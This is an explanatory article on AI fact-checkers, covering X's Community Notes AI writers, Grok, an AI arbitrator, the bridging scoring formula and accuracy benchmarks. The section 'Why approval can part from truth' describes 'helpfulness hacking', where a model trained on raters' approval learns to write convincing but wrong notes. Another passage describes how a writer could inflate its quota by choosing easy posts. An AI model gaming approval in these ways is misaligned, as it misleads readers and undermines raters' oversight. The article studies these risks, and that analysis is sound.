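# AI systems as fact-checkers and judges of disputed claims

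## What AI fact-checkers are and what is asked of them

An AI fact-checker is a computer system that looks for evidence on a claim and judges whether the evidence supports it. Almost all combine a search tool with a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of it. Until a few years ago, specialists did this work, mostly journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes. AI systems now check more claims on social networks than any newsroom could, and in a few places people have begun using them to help settle disputes between two parties.

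### Three roles

The most visible AI checkers propose corrections to posts on X, formerly Twitter. They do this through Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write short sourced corrections and other volunteers, the raters, judge them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other approve it, a scoring method called bridging. Automated accounts, called AI note writers, can also propose notes, which are labelled as AI. In October 2025, one such account, Zesty Walnut Grackle, proposed a note under an MSNBC clip of a large crowd at the No Kings protests in Boston. The note dated the video to 2017, but the video was from that same month. Raters never approved the note, but according to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them for a tweet that has since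 disappeared. The bot later posted a correction with a picture of its mistaken note.

A chatbot, by contrast, answers whoever asks. In June 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two photographs of uniformed troops asleep on a crowded floor, soon after President Donald Trump had sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* recounts that users immediately tagged Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to ask whether the pictures were real. Musk also owns X, where Grok replies publicly under the post in question.

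The third job is to decide between two sides. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private hearings as an alternative to court, offers an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it. They submit their claims and evidence and confirm that the system has summarised them correctly. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final decision, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. The parties do not see the draft. By March 2026 the tool had not yet produced an award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so the association's figures for time and money saved cannot come from finished cases.

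These jobs differ most in who has the final say. Raters can keep an AI's note off a post, and the human arbitrator can rewrite an award, but nobody reviews Grok's replies before users read them. In practice, Grok also tends to judge disputes, because people call on it during arguments. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, sorted 41,735 exchanges from the second half of 2025 by the role Grok played. They found that users treated it as a "truth arbiter" when several people disagreed, and as an "advocate" when one of them wanted support.

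### How these systems arrived

Twitter began the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first only a small group of Americans took part, and their notes appeared on a separate site, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street. In late 2022 the notes moved under the posts and the programme was renamed Community Notes.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had paid independent organisations to check posts. The Associated Press' *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025) reported that on 7 January 2025 Meta announced it would drop them, starting in the United States, and copy X's community notes. The American partnerships ended on 7 April, according to PPC Land's *Meta ends fact checking program in favor of community notes* (2025). Between those dates, Grok started answering people who tagged it in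 public posts on X. Users were already trying the feature in the first week of March, according to heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*.

X announced its pilot for AI note writers on 1 July 2025, according to The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025). It admitted the first one on 2 September, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, the X team that built and runs the Community Writer, now the largest AI note writer. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator became available on 3 November 2025, the date of the association's announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing half of all the notes that X's users could see, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots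 now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

The volunteers who write Community Notes still rely on professional fact-checkers. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) started with the 1.5 million notes written up to January 2025 and classified every link in the 664,000 English ones that addressed misinformation. At least 5 percent of these notes cited a professional fact-check. The share was 7 percent among notes that raters found helpful and 1 percent among those they found unhelpful. An earlier study had put the overall figure at 1.2 percent, perhaps because it used a shorter list of fact-checkers and counted newspapers' fact-checking desks as ordinary news. Posts tied to a broader narrative or conspiracy theory were about twice as likely to receive a note with a link to a professional fact-check.

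Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely "heavily" on professional fact-checking, which is a strong word given that only 7 percent of those notes link to it. That figure is a minimum, however, since a volunteer may read a fact-check and cite only the document it led to. The dependence is greatest for conspiracy theories, which nobody can debunk from scratch in a couple of sentences. AI note writers also draw on professional fact-checkers. R Street found that the sources they cite most include Reuters, the BBC, Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact.

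### The steps of a check

Professional fact-checkers choose a claim, gather evidence, reach a verdict and write it up. AI checkers follow much the same steps, and several people who build them have published the details. nathanpmyoung, who developed the bot behind the first AI-written note that X displayed, describes it in *World's First AI Community Note*. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, built a bot that covers American politics and works in public view. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* lists the bot's refusals along with its notes.

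An AI fact-checker must first identify the claim to check. A post may be a joke or a question, or it may mix several assertions with an insult. nathanpmyoung instructs the model to name the exact factual assertion in the post, and a later filter discards drafts about sarcastic or rhetorical posts. Mahadevan's bot uses a cheap model to filter out everything off-topic.

The next step is retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to use as evidence. Mahadevan's bot searches PolitiFact and a Google database of fact-checks, then the wider web if needed. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that state and local government websites frequently block automated visitors. An election official may also explain an incident on Facebook, where the bot cannot read the explanation even though any person can. The bot then has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker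 publishes the same information elsewhere.

Weighing the evidence mostly means checking whether a document addresses the claim itself or only a similar one. One of the most common reasons Mahadevan's bot drops a post is that the fact-check it found covers only a related topic. Language models also invent web addresses, so nathanpmyoung's bot opens the page it is about to cite and checks whether the text supports the note. If a draft from the Community Writer claims that an image comes from an earlier event, a separate model compares screenshots of the post and the source, and the source must contain exactly the same image.

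The verdict is the label the checker gives the claim, such as true, false, mixed or not enough information. AI note writers have less choice, because X's interface accepts their notes only on posts they classify as misleading. Abstention means declining to give a verdict because there is too little evidence. Mahadevan's bot abstains or drops the post most of the time.

Last, the system explains its verdict. A chatbot writes a paragraph or so, while nathanpmyoung's bot writes under 280 characters plus links. A good explanation lets the reader check the source, but the model may not have reached its verdict for the reasons it gives.

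### Four kinds of claim

All of this works well when somebody has already settled the matter. DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, separates claims a bot can look up, such as when polling places close, from claims someone on the spot has to investigate, such as that a video shows a worker tampering with ballots. Two other kinds of claim are harder to check than either of these. The table gives an example of each of the four kinds, all about the troops in Los Angeles.

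| Kind of claim | Example | A defensible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | "Trump sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles in June 2025." | True. |
| Fact not yet established | "The troops stopped the unrest from spreading." | Not enough information. |
| True statement that misleads by framing | "The first President Bush also took command of California's National Guard during unrest in Los Angeles, in 1992." | True, but California's governor asked for federal help in 1992 and objected in 2025. |
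| Dispute of values | "Trump was right to send the troops." | No verdict. The reply can give the relevant facts and the main reasons on each side. |

The claim about the spread of unrest is either true or false, but nobody can rerun that week without the troops to find out, so calling it "false" would be as unfounded as calling it "true". Language models are prone to calling unproven claims false. nathanpmyoung complains that the bot "loves to say that something didn't happen" after seeing only a small sample of search results. The bot's instructions tell it to state only what the source shows. When a rumour spread in late summer 2025 that Trump had died, the instructions ruled out a note calling the rumour false, since for all the bot knew it might have been right. They recommended a note reporting that Trump had been seen golfing on 29 August, with a link.

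With the 1992 comparison the label "true" is correct and leaves the reader worse informed. A checker can supply the missing fact, but it has to decide which fact is missing. A critic of Trump would add that more than fifty people died in the 1992 riots. A supporter would add that protesters in 2025 burned cars and threw rocks at officers. Both additions are accurate, and choosing between them is already a judgement about what matters. This is also the territory where AI note writers spend much of their time: R Street found that they tagged 80 percent of their notes as supplying "missing important context", against 60 percent for human writers. (A note can carry several tags, and 68 percent of the AI notes also alleged a factual error.)

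A true/false verdict makes no sense for the last row. Facts such as how many people were hurt and what the police could have managed alone bear on whether the president was right, but they do not determine how much weight public order should have against a state's authority over its own streets. A claim is contested when informed people still disagree about it. They may disagree because of missing evidence, disputed terms or values like these, and the reply should make clear which.

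People ask AI fact-checkers a mix of factual and moral questions. Mei and colleagues saw people ask Grok whether women have contributed to scientific progress, which is settled, and how far colonialism harmed Africans, which involves both history and moral judgment. Others asked whether it is just to arm Ukraine if more people will die as a result. Raters' most common complaint about AI notes is that they are unnecessary, which R Street attributes to bots trying to correct posts that contain no factual claim.

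### What "aligned" would mean here

People who work on AI call a system aligned when it does what those who build and depend on it have good reason to want. An aligned fact-checker should be accurate. It should be candid about uncertainty, so that readers can tell a settled matter from a guess. It should be even-handed, applying the same standard of evidence whichever side a claim helps. It should be correctable, so that people can find its errors and get them fixed. It should also avoid weakening other ways of finding things out, such as local newspapers and readers' habit of opening links to check sources themselves.

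Most people would agree with all five, but a designer cannot fully meet them all. A bot that writes only when the evidence is conclusive will make few errors but leave many false posts uncorrected. Candour can also make an answer less direct. A reader who asks whether the president is dead wants a yes or a no, and a sentence about golf, though scrupulous, leaves them to draw the conclusion themselves.

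Even-handedness causes the sharpest conflict, partly because people use the word to mean either applying one standard to everyone or correcting each side equally often. A checker that applies one standard may correct one party more than the other if that party's supporters post more falsehoods in a given month, and those supporters will see this as bias. Community Notes requires agreement across the divide, which makes it hard for one camp to capture the system but also lets either camp easily block a note. In June 2026 users wrote about fifty notes to correct an obviously false rumour about the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. DiResta reports that none of them appeared, so in this case the agreement requirement kept accurate notes from readers. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in October NewsGuard,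 a company that tracks false claims online, found no note on 93.1 percent of the false claims about the midterm elections that it examined. That figure does not separate notes that raters blocked from notes that nobody wrote.

An AI fact-checker has to accept some objections or it will repeat its mistakes, but if it accepts them all, it will end up agreeing with whoever is most persistent. Mei and colleagues often saw Grok defend its answers against users who disputed them, and change its position when it concluded that it had used a biased source. This is roughly the right behaviour, provided Grok can tell the two situations apart. X has tried a more formal system called Collaborative Notes, in which an AI drafts a note and revises it after people rate it and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that a note becomes harder to change once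 raters have found it helpful, unless it proves inaccurate, and that its status locks after two weeks without changes. These rules protect good notes from pressure, but they can also preserve bad notes that nobody caught in time.

People want other ways of checking claims to survive alongside AI fact-checkers, but the quicker and more accurate a free checker becomes, the less reason anyone has to write a note or pay for a newspaper. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that requests for notes, new notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch, although the timing alone does not show that Grok caused the fall. AI checkers themselves depend on people continuing to do this work. When a rumour starts about a polling place, DiResta's bot often has nothing to cite until a local reporter or a fact-checker has found out what happened there.

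## How Community Notes chooses notes and how AI learns to write them

The same scoring system decides which notes by volunteers and AI writers appear under posts, and most never do. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that X had shown just under 11 percent of the 2.3 million notes that had collected enough ratings by June 2026.

### The scoring rule

Twitter's first rule was a supermajority. A note appeared if at least 84 percent of its ratings were favourable, which a well-organised group could arrange. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced it. They worked at Twitter at the time, and X still builds on their formula. It predicts every single rating, counting Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0:

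> predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean is a baseline common to all ratings, and is 0.17 on X's full data according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). The rater intercept measures how lenient a rater is, since some people approve nearly everything. The note intercept, which X uses as the note's score, measures how much higher a note is rated than its raters' leniency and viewpoints would predict.

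The two factors represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Each is a positive or negative number, so their product raises the prediction when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The model estimates the raters' factors from who has agreed with whom in the past, without anyone labeling the raters. The resulting factors closely follow politics. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that negative factors go with left-leaning rating patterns and positive ones with right-leaning patterns.

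To fit the model, a computer searches for the values that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty at 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. Because the factors, which represent viewpoint, are penalized less, approval is attributed to viewpoint wherever the ratings allow.

Suppose 100 raters of average leniency, all with a factor of +1, rate a note Helpful. The overall mean accounts for 0.17 of each rating, and the note's intercept and factor can share the remaining 0.83 in any proportion. The split with the lowest regularization penalty gives five sixths to the factor, so the intercept is only about 0.14. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 raters have a factor of −1 instead. A positive note factor would improve the predictions for one half and worsen them for the other, so it stays at zero and the intercept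 must account for all 0.83. The old supermajority rule would have shown the note in both cases, because every rater found it helpful.

X's threshold for showing a note is an intercept of 0.40, so only the second note passes and becomes "Currently Rated Helpful". A note at −0.08 or below becomes "Currently Rated Not Helpful", and anything in between stays hidden as "Needs More Ratings". *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same two thresholds for the core of X's open-source code, although *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the lower one at −0.05. Andreou and Sirivianos list further conditions that the full system now adds: separate models for particular topics and groups of raters, a minimum surplus of favourable ratings, and a limit of 0.5 on the size of the note factor, which keeps out strongly one-sided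 notes.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the idea on Twitter users in December 2021. Democrats found notes selected by the new model about three percentage points more helpful than notes selected by simpler rules, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful.

Notes with few ratings are at a disadvantage. Li and Bakker explain that the penalty on a note's intercept is the same however many ratings the note has, while the evidence pushing the intercept away from zero grows with every rating. If each rating leaves 0.5 for the intercept to explain, the best-fitting intercept is 0.5 × n / (n + penalty), where n is the number of ratings. With a penalty of 10, the intercept is 2.5 / 15 = 0.17 after 5 ratings and 25 / 60 = 0.42 after 50. Raters think equally well of the note in both cases, but its score is high enough for X to show it only in the second.

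The 10 keeps the arithmetic easy but exaggerates the effect. With the published value of 0.15, the same formula would give 0.49 after only five ratings. A note also effectively needs about ten ratings before X will show it. Miller and colleagues found that 54 percent of the notes stuck at "Needs More Ratings" in June 2026 had fewer than that.

The formula also places every rater on a single line, so it captures only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it with two lines and found that the second improved its predictions of ratings it had not seen. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters by politics, X had shown 71.5 percent of those that also barely divided raters on the second line, and 11.7 percent of those that divided them most. Adding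 the second line would not get those divisive notes shown under the current rule, since their intercepts are low either way, but it would reveal that people at one end of that line find them helpful.

### What an AI writer has to do

An AI writer starts by submitting notes that no rater sees. X decides whether to admit the writer based on its 50 most recent notes, using three checks that Miller and colleagues describe. At least 95 percent of the notes must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass a detector for harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model trained on past ratings to predict whether raters will find that a note addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion. At least 30 percent of the notes must have ClaimOpinion scores above those of the lowest-scoring fifth of shown notes, and no more than 30 percent may score as low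 as the bottom twentieth.

None of this tests whether a note is true. A link passes if the page loads, whatever the page contains. X's developer guide includes a yes-or-no field for whether the sources are trustworthy, but the AI writer fills it in. By the time of Miller and colleagues' paper, 65 accounts had started the entry process and 32 had published notes for rating. Only five of the others had failed the ClaimOpinion check. Most of the rest either never submitted 50 notes or passed and then published nothing.

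Once admitted, an AI writer gets posts to write notes on from four feeds. X sorts posts by how strongly users seem to want a note, and gives more weight to users whose earlier requests led to notes that were shown. Posts usually enter the largest feed first and reach the smaller ones as more people request a note.

| Feed | Posts per day | What puts a post there | Median age of posts | What a writer needs for access |
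|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | Several requests for a note, with the strongest demand | 10 hours | Admission only |
| Large | 2,308 | Several requests | 10 hours | 100 notes written, a hit rate of at least 5%, and no more than 10% of notes rated Not Helpful |
| XL | 6,489 | One request | 9 hours | The same as for Large |
| XXL | 24,389 | One indirect sign, such as a user asking Grok whether the post is true | 3 hours | The same, plus a surplus of 100 shown notes over Not Helpful ones in the past 90 days |

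The hit rate in the last column also determines how many notes the writer may submit each day. It is the number of shown notes minus those rated Not Helpful, divided by all notes, including undecided ones. The main version covers 14 days and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. If a writer has 100 notes that count, with 18 shown, 4 rated Not Helpful and 78 undecided, its hit rate is (18 − 4) / 100, or 14 percent.

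A writer with a hit rate of 10 percent may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent may submit 500, the maximum. Between 10 and 15 percent, each extra percentage point adds 30 notes to the limit, so a writer with 14 percent may submit 170. Writers also can't exceed five times their recent daily average, so one who has averaged 20 notes a day may submit at most 100. New writers may submit ten a day. If raters reject eight of a writer's last ten decided notes, the limit falls to two a day.

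According to Alimohammadi and colleagues, human volunteers lose the right to write notes when at least three of their five latest notes end up rated Not Helpful. Among human notes that attract enough ratings to judge, 10.4 percent are shown and 9.0 percent are rated Not Helpful. The difference gives a hit rate of 1.4 percent, and an AI writer with that record could submit only five notes a day.

A writer can earn a larger quota by choosing posts on which people will agree. An accurate note that one camp refuses to approve counts the same toward the quota as an empty one. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had shown 27.2 percent of notes about scams and fraud, but only 6.7 percent of those about immigration and 6.3 percent of those about Israel and Gaza. An AI writer that kept to scams would earn a large quota far more easily than one that wrote about immigration.

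### One post through the Community Writer

The Community Writer follows the same rules as outside developers' bots, even though X's team runs it. Miller and colleagues describe its design as of June 2026. To see how the parts fit together, suppose someone posts a photograph of a flooded airport with the caption "this morning", and a reader replies by asking Grok whether it is true.

That one reply can be enough to put the post in the XXL feed, sometimes within minutes. The Notable Post Model, a small neural network, then estimates whether the post will ever receive a shown note from anyone. It uses the post's text, its age, the likes and replies so far, the author's number of followers and what happened to earlier notes on that author's posts. A false post that hardly anyone sees is a poor candidate, because a note on it would never collect ten ratings. The model lets through about 17 percent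 of the posts in the XXL feed. Posts in the Small feed skip this step, since people have already asked for notes on all of them.

Two versions of Grok now research the photograph. Grok 4.20, the general model, works from long instructions about when a note is worthwhile and how to write one. CN Grok has had extra training on Community Notes data and needs only brief instructions, along with any sources users suggested when they requested a note. Both can search the web and X, and look at images and video. Either may decline to write a note if the post seems fine or the sources are insufficient. Otherwise, each can write up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best from each model.

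Suppose both models find a news article about a flood at the same airport in 2019, and both draft a note saying that the picture is old. The drafts then go to three more models, called rejectors:

- The Helpfulness Rejector, another specially trained Grok, predicts whether raters will approve the note. It is more lenient when many people have asked for one.
- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the Community Writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures, and blocks it if it repeats a recognisable mistake.
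- The Screenshot Rejector checks that the article really contains the photograph in the post. If its first answer is no, it tries three more times, and all three answers must be yes.

If both drafts survive, the Community Writer submits CN Grok's, and on a random tenth of posts it may also submit the other. During the four weeks that Miller and colleagues measured, the writers and rejectors together narrowed about 77,000 posts with drafts from the XXL feed to about 9,000 with submitted notes.

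If the first attempt on a very new post fails, the system can try again 45 minutes later, when users may have suggested better sources. It also reconsiders notes that are still waiting for approval after one hour and after three hours. A fourth rejector lets a revised note through only if it differs meaningfully from the original, for instance by adding a better source.

Once raters can see the airport note, a Deletion Model checks its ratings every minute. X supplies the number of favourable and unfavourable ratings from raters with negative, neutral and positive factors, along with the reasons they ticked, such as weak sourcing. The model can withdraw the note after five ratings, or after three if the signs are very bad. Withdrawn notes still count against the quota. This is meant to save raters' time, which Miller and colleagues treat as limited.

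### Learning from raters

Miller and colleagues describe CN Grok's training only in outline, saying that it uses data on what people found helpful in the past. A year earlier, academics and members of the same X team published a fuller plan in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025). They call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback.

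In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, each answer gets a score, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Chatbot companies often get the scores from human feedback. A small group of people compares pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has read.

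Li and colleagues want to replace the small group with the whole community of raters. Their reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would rate a draft note. The system would combine these predictions into an expected note intercept, the number X uses as a note's score, and train the writer to raise it. For example, with equal numbers of raters with factors of +1 and −1, and ignoring the penalties, a draft predicted to average 0.9 from one side and 0.2 from the other has an expected intercept of 0.38. A draft predicted to average 0.7 from both has 0.53. The training would favour the second draft, even though one side would rate the first more highly.

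This method gives little reward to a note that pleases only one camp. That is an advantage over training on the preferences of a few paid labellers, whose shared politics could enter the model unnoticed. However, Li and colleagues expect it to produce a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest giving some reward for notes that try a new style or line of research, so that the model keeps exploring after it has found a safe formula.

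### Why approval can part from truth

Li and colleagues also name a more serious risk, "helpfulness hacking". The model learns to write notes that raters approve, but raters can approve notes that are wrong.

In the airport example, the photograph could really date from this morning even though the 2019 article shows the same terminal under water from almost the same angle. If the Screenshot Rejector mistakes one picture for the other on its first look, the draft passes. Raters then see a calm, short note with a link to a newspaper, and those who open the link find a flooded terminal, much as the note led them to expect. Because the flood has nothing to do with party politics, left and right approve the note at similar rates, so the note factor stays close to zero and all that approval goes into the intercept.

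The bridging formula discounts approval only when it follows viewpoint. Approval for any other reason raises a note's intercept, whether that reason is good evidence or a confident tone. Bridging therefore defends well against partisan errors but poorly against errors that both sides share. Training adds to the problem because the reward model gives high scores to drafts that resemble notes raters have approved before, and the AI writer learns to produce more of them. This can happen without any aim to deceive. Li and colleagues expect the danger to grow with the models' abilities, since a better researcher can assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim.

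Something close to this has already happened. The AI note that wrongly dated the Boston protest video to 2017 had the same form as the imaginary airport note. Raters never approved it, which is evidence in the system's favor, but one case is little indication of how often they would catch such a mistake.

Estimates of how many approved notes are wrong vary a good deal. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) compared an automated check of notes' relevance and correctness with raters' decisions. The two disagreed on 5.5 percent of the notes that raters had called Not Helpful. On notes rated Helpful, they disagreed in 11.7 percent of cases for relevance and 14.0 percent for correctness. Two human experts reviewed these cases and found notes whose sources did not support them, notes that distorted their sources and notes that drew conclusions too broad for the evidence. The paper suggests that raters often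 reward fluent writing over factual rigour. However, Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and others that found 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. The two results are compatible, because a note can be accurate and still cite a page that fails to prove it. Both date from before AI writers produced many notes, so they don't show what happens once a model trains on raters' approval.

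*GITSEARCH* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) points out that raters may also reject an accurate note because it leaves out context they wanted or answers the wrong claim. In its collection of notes on 78,698 posts about American politics, ratings gave 3.57 percent of the notes a status of Helpful and 4.19 percent a status of Not Helpful, while about 92 percent never got a decision. A model trained on this record learns little about the accurate notes among that 92 percent, and scoring it by hit rate rewards it for avoiding the posts those notes were on.

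Measuring whether notes inform people does not fully show whether the notes are accurate either. Wojcik and colleagues wanted notes to be "objectively informative" as well as popular, so they tested whether readers who saw a note agreed less with the post. In their April 2022 survey, agreement was about 26 percent lower among those readers. That is a good result if the note is right, but a persuasive note on a true post would also lower agreement.

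Some parts of the system use evidence. The two writers research a post before drafting a note and can decline to write one when sources are insufficient. The Screenshot Rejector compares the source with the post, but only for posts with pictures or video. ClaimOpinion, the Helpfulness Rejector and the Deletion Model all predict what raters will decide, so they are likely to let through errors that raters would miss.

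The designers' main answer is that people keep the final say. Li and colleagues argue that the public trusts Community Notes because of who judges the notes, not who drafts them, and Miller and colleagues call human contributors the programme's "ultimate authority". No AI system votes on notes, and a note that raters dislike stays hidden even if every model predicted they would approve it. This is a substantial protection, but it depends on how well raters can spot mistakes, and it covers only the notes they see. Models trained to predict raters' approval discard most drafts before raters see any.

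Raters also have a reason to go along with one another. The original system ignored ratings from anyone who had matched the eventual outcome less than 66 percent of the time. Together with another filter on note authors, this removed about half of all raters. In September 2022, Twitter also began requiring a good record of agreement from anyone who wanted to write notes. A rater who examines the two airport pictures closely and votes Not Helpful will lose standing if everyone else approves the note.

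Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for the effects of that rule by comparing ratings from before and after October 2022. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained moved towards the middle. Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, the correlation between viewpoint and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The rule may not explain all of this, because Elon Musk bought Twitter that same month, but early members shifted more than newcomers, as one would expect if the rule had changed their habits. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent, even when they usually disagree with the majority. Their method predicts future ratings better than X's does, but ratings alone cannot show whether it also selects more accurate notes.

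Li and colleagues suggest using AI to help raters examine notes more carefully. One AI would argue against a note by checking its sources and searching for contrary evidence, another would defend it, and the rater would decide between them. The researchers concede that these assistants could make the same mistakes as the AI writers. In the airport case, the AI arguing against the note would have to detect that the two photographs differ, which the Screenshot Rejector failed to detect.

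## Accuracy tests on claims with known answers

Claims that professionals have already judged provide a more direct test of accuracy than raters' approval. Researchers usually give a model hundreds or thousands of such claims, some true and some false, and score its answers against the professionals' verdicts. Journalists and monitoring groups more often pick a few known falsehoods, put them to chatbots and count how many answers repeat them.

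### PolitiFact as the answer key

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, collected nearly every claim PolitiFact checked from its launch in 2007 to October 2024. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on a sample, and their main results cover 6,137 claims. They gave the models each claim, said who had made it, and asked for one of PolitiFact's six labels: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false, or "pants on fire" (false and ridiculous). The models could also answer "not enough information".

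They used macro F1 because counting correct answers can mislead when most claims share a label. For example, if eight of ten claims are false, a checker that calls all ten false gets eight right without showing any ability to tell true from false. A checker that recognises both true claims and six of the false ones also gets eight right.

F1 measures a checker's accuracy on one label at a time. Precision is the share of claims given the label that deserved it. Recall is the share of claims deserving the label that received it. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

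| | "False" | "True" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | Precision 0.80, recall 1.00, F1 0.89 | Never used, F1 0 | 0.44 |
| Checker B | Precision 1.00, recall 0.75, F1 0.86 | Precision 0.50, recall 1.00, F1 0.67 | 0.76 |

Accuracy on a six-label scale gives no credit for near misses, so rating a half-true claim "mostly true" counts against a model as much as rating it "pants on fire".

Every model did badly when answering from memory alone, with scores between 0.14 and 0.38. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, scored only 0.06 higher on average than standard models. This is unsurprising, since longer reasoning cannot supply a budget figure the model never learned. The table gives some of the scores.

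| Model | From memory | With its own web search | With six curated summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |

Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal and Google's not at all. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers. GPT-4o's search version linked to the PolitiFact article containing the reference verdict in 46 percent of its answers. A chatbot should find that article for someone who has just come across an old rumour, but finding it is poor evidence that the model could have checked the claim before PolitiFact did.

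The last column has the same problem, but worse. DeVerna and colleagues had an older model summarise 24,451 PolitiFact articles, then gave each tested model the summaries most similar to the claim. Scores rose by 233 percent on average. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and when models were given six summaries, the summary of the right article was among them 98 percent of the time. A model could get nearly full marks by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict.

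In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, most models given a library of finished fact-checks could recognise a repeated claim and pass on the existing verdict, though the smallest Llama model couldn't do so reliably even when the answer was supplied. This ability is useful because political rumours come back constantly, and Mahadevan's bot, which searches PolitiFact first, relies on it. DeVerna and colleagues also conclude that the models are limited by access to the right information and reason over it well enough. Their experiment can't establish that the models reason well enough, because copying a label takes no reasoning about evidence. A fair test would remove the verdict and the article's conclusions and leave only the facts.

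The sources that OpenAI's search models cited leaned left. DeVerna and colleagues placed each website on a scale from −1, for sites that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to +1, for sites that only Republicans shared. Citations clustered around −0.3, which is PolitiFact's position, but the lean remained without PolitiFact. NewsGuard rated nearly 99 percent of the cited sources generally credible, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The lean could come from the models, their search engines or a link between an outlet's accuracy and its audience's politics. The study can't separate these causes, and a source's readership doesn't determine whether a given article is right.

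### Newer models, same fact-checker

All 15 of those models date from 2024 or early 2025. In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki's *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) tested seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 800 PolitiFact claims. The study mainly examined whether the job of the person posting a claim affects the verdict, but it also measured accuracy on claims with no information about the poster. The models had to answer "true" or "false" without searching, and reasoning was switched off or set low in models that had it.

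Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false claims, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.79 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Memory is therefore still a weak basis for fact-checking, at least when models answer with little reasoning. The two weakest models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, erred mostly by rejecting true claims. They called 68 to 70 percent of the true claims false, and their overall scores imply that they caught more than 90 percent of the false ones.

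### When the answer leaks

Old claims make convenient tests, but a model's training data may include information that nobody had when the claims were new, a problem called test leakage. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, use the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim in April 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021, after the idea had begun to attract serious attention. A model tested on the claim today has been trained on text showing how the argument developed.

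Test answers can leak into a model's training data. Lu and Setiawan tested Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 2,554 claims, then repeated the test with the names of people, places and other entities replaced by placeholders. The share of true claims it correctly labelled fell from 42 percent to 13 percent. Its rating of one true claim, that Russia had developed a vaccine against COVID-19, changed from certainly true to certainly false.

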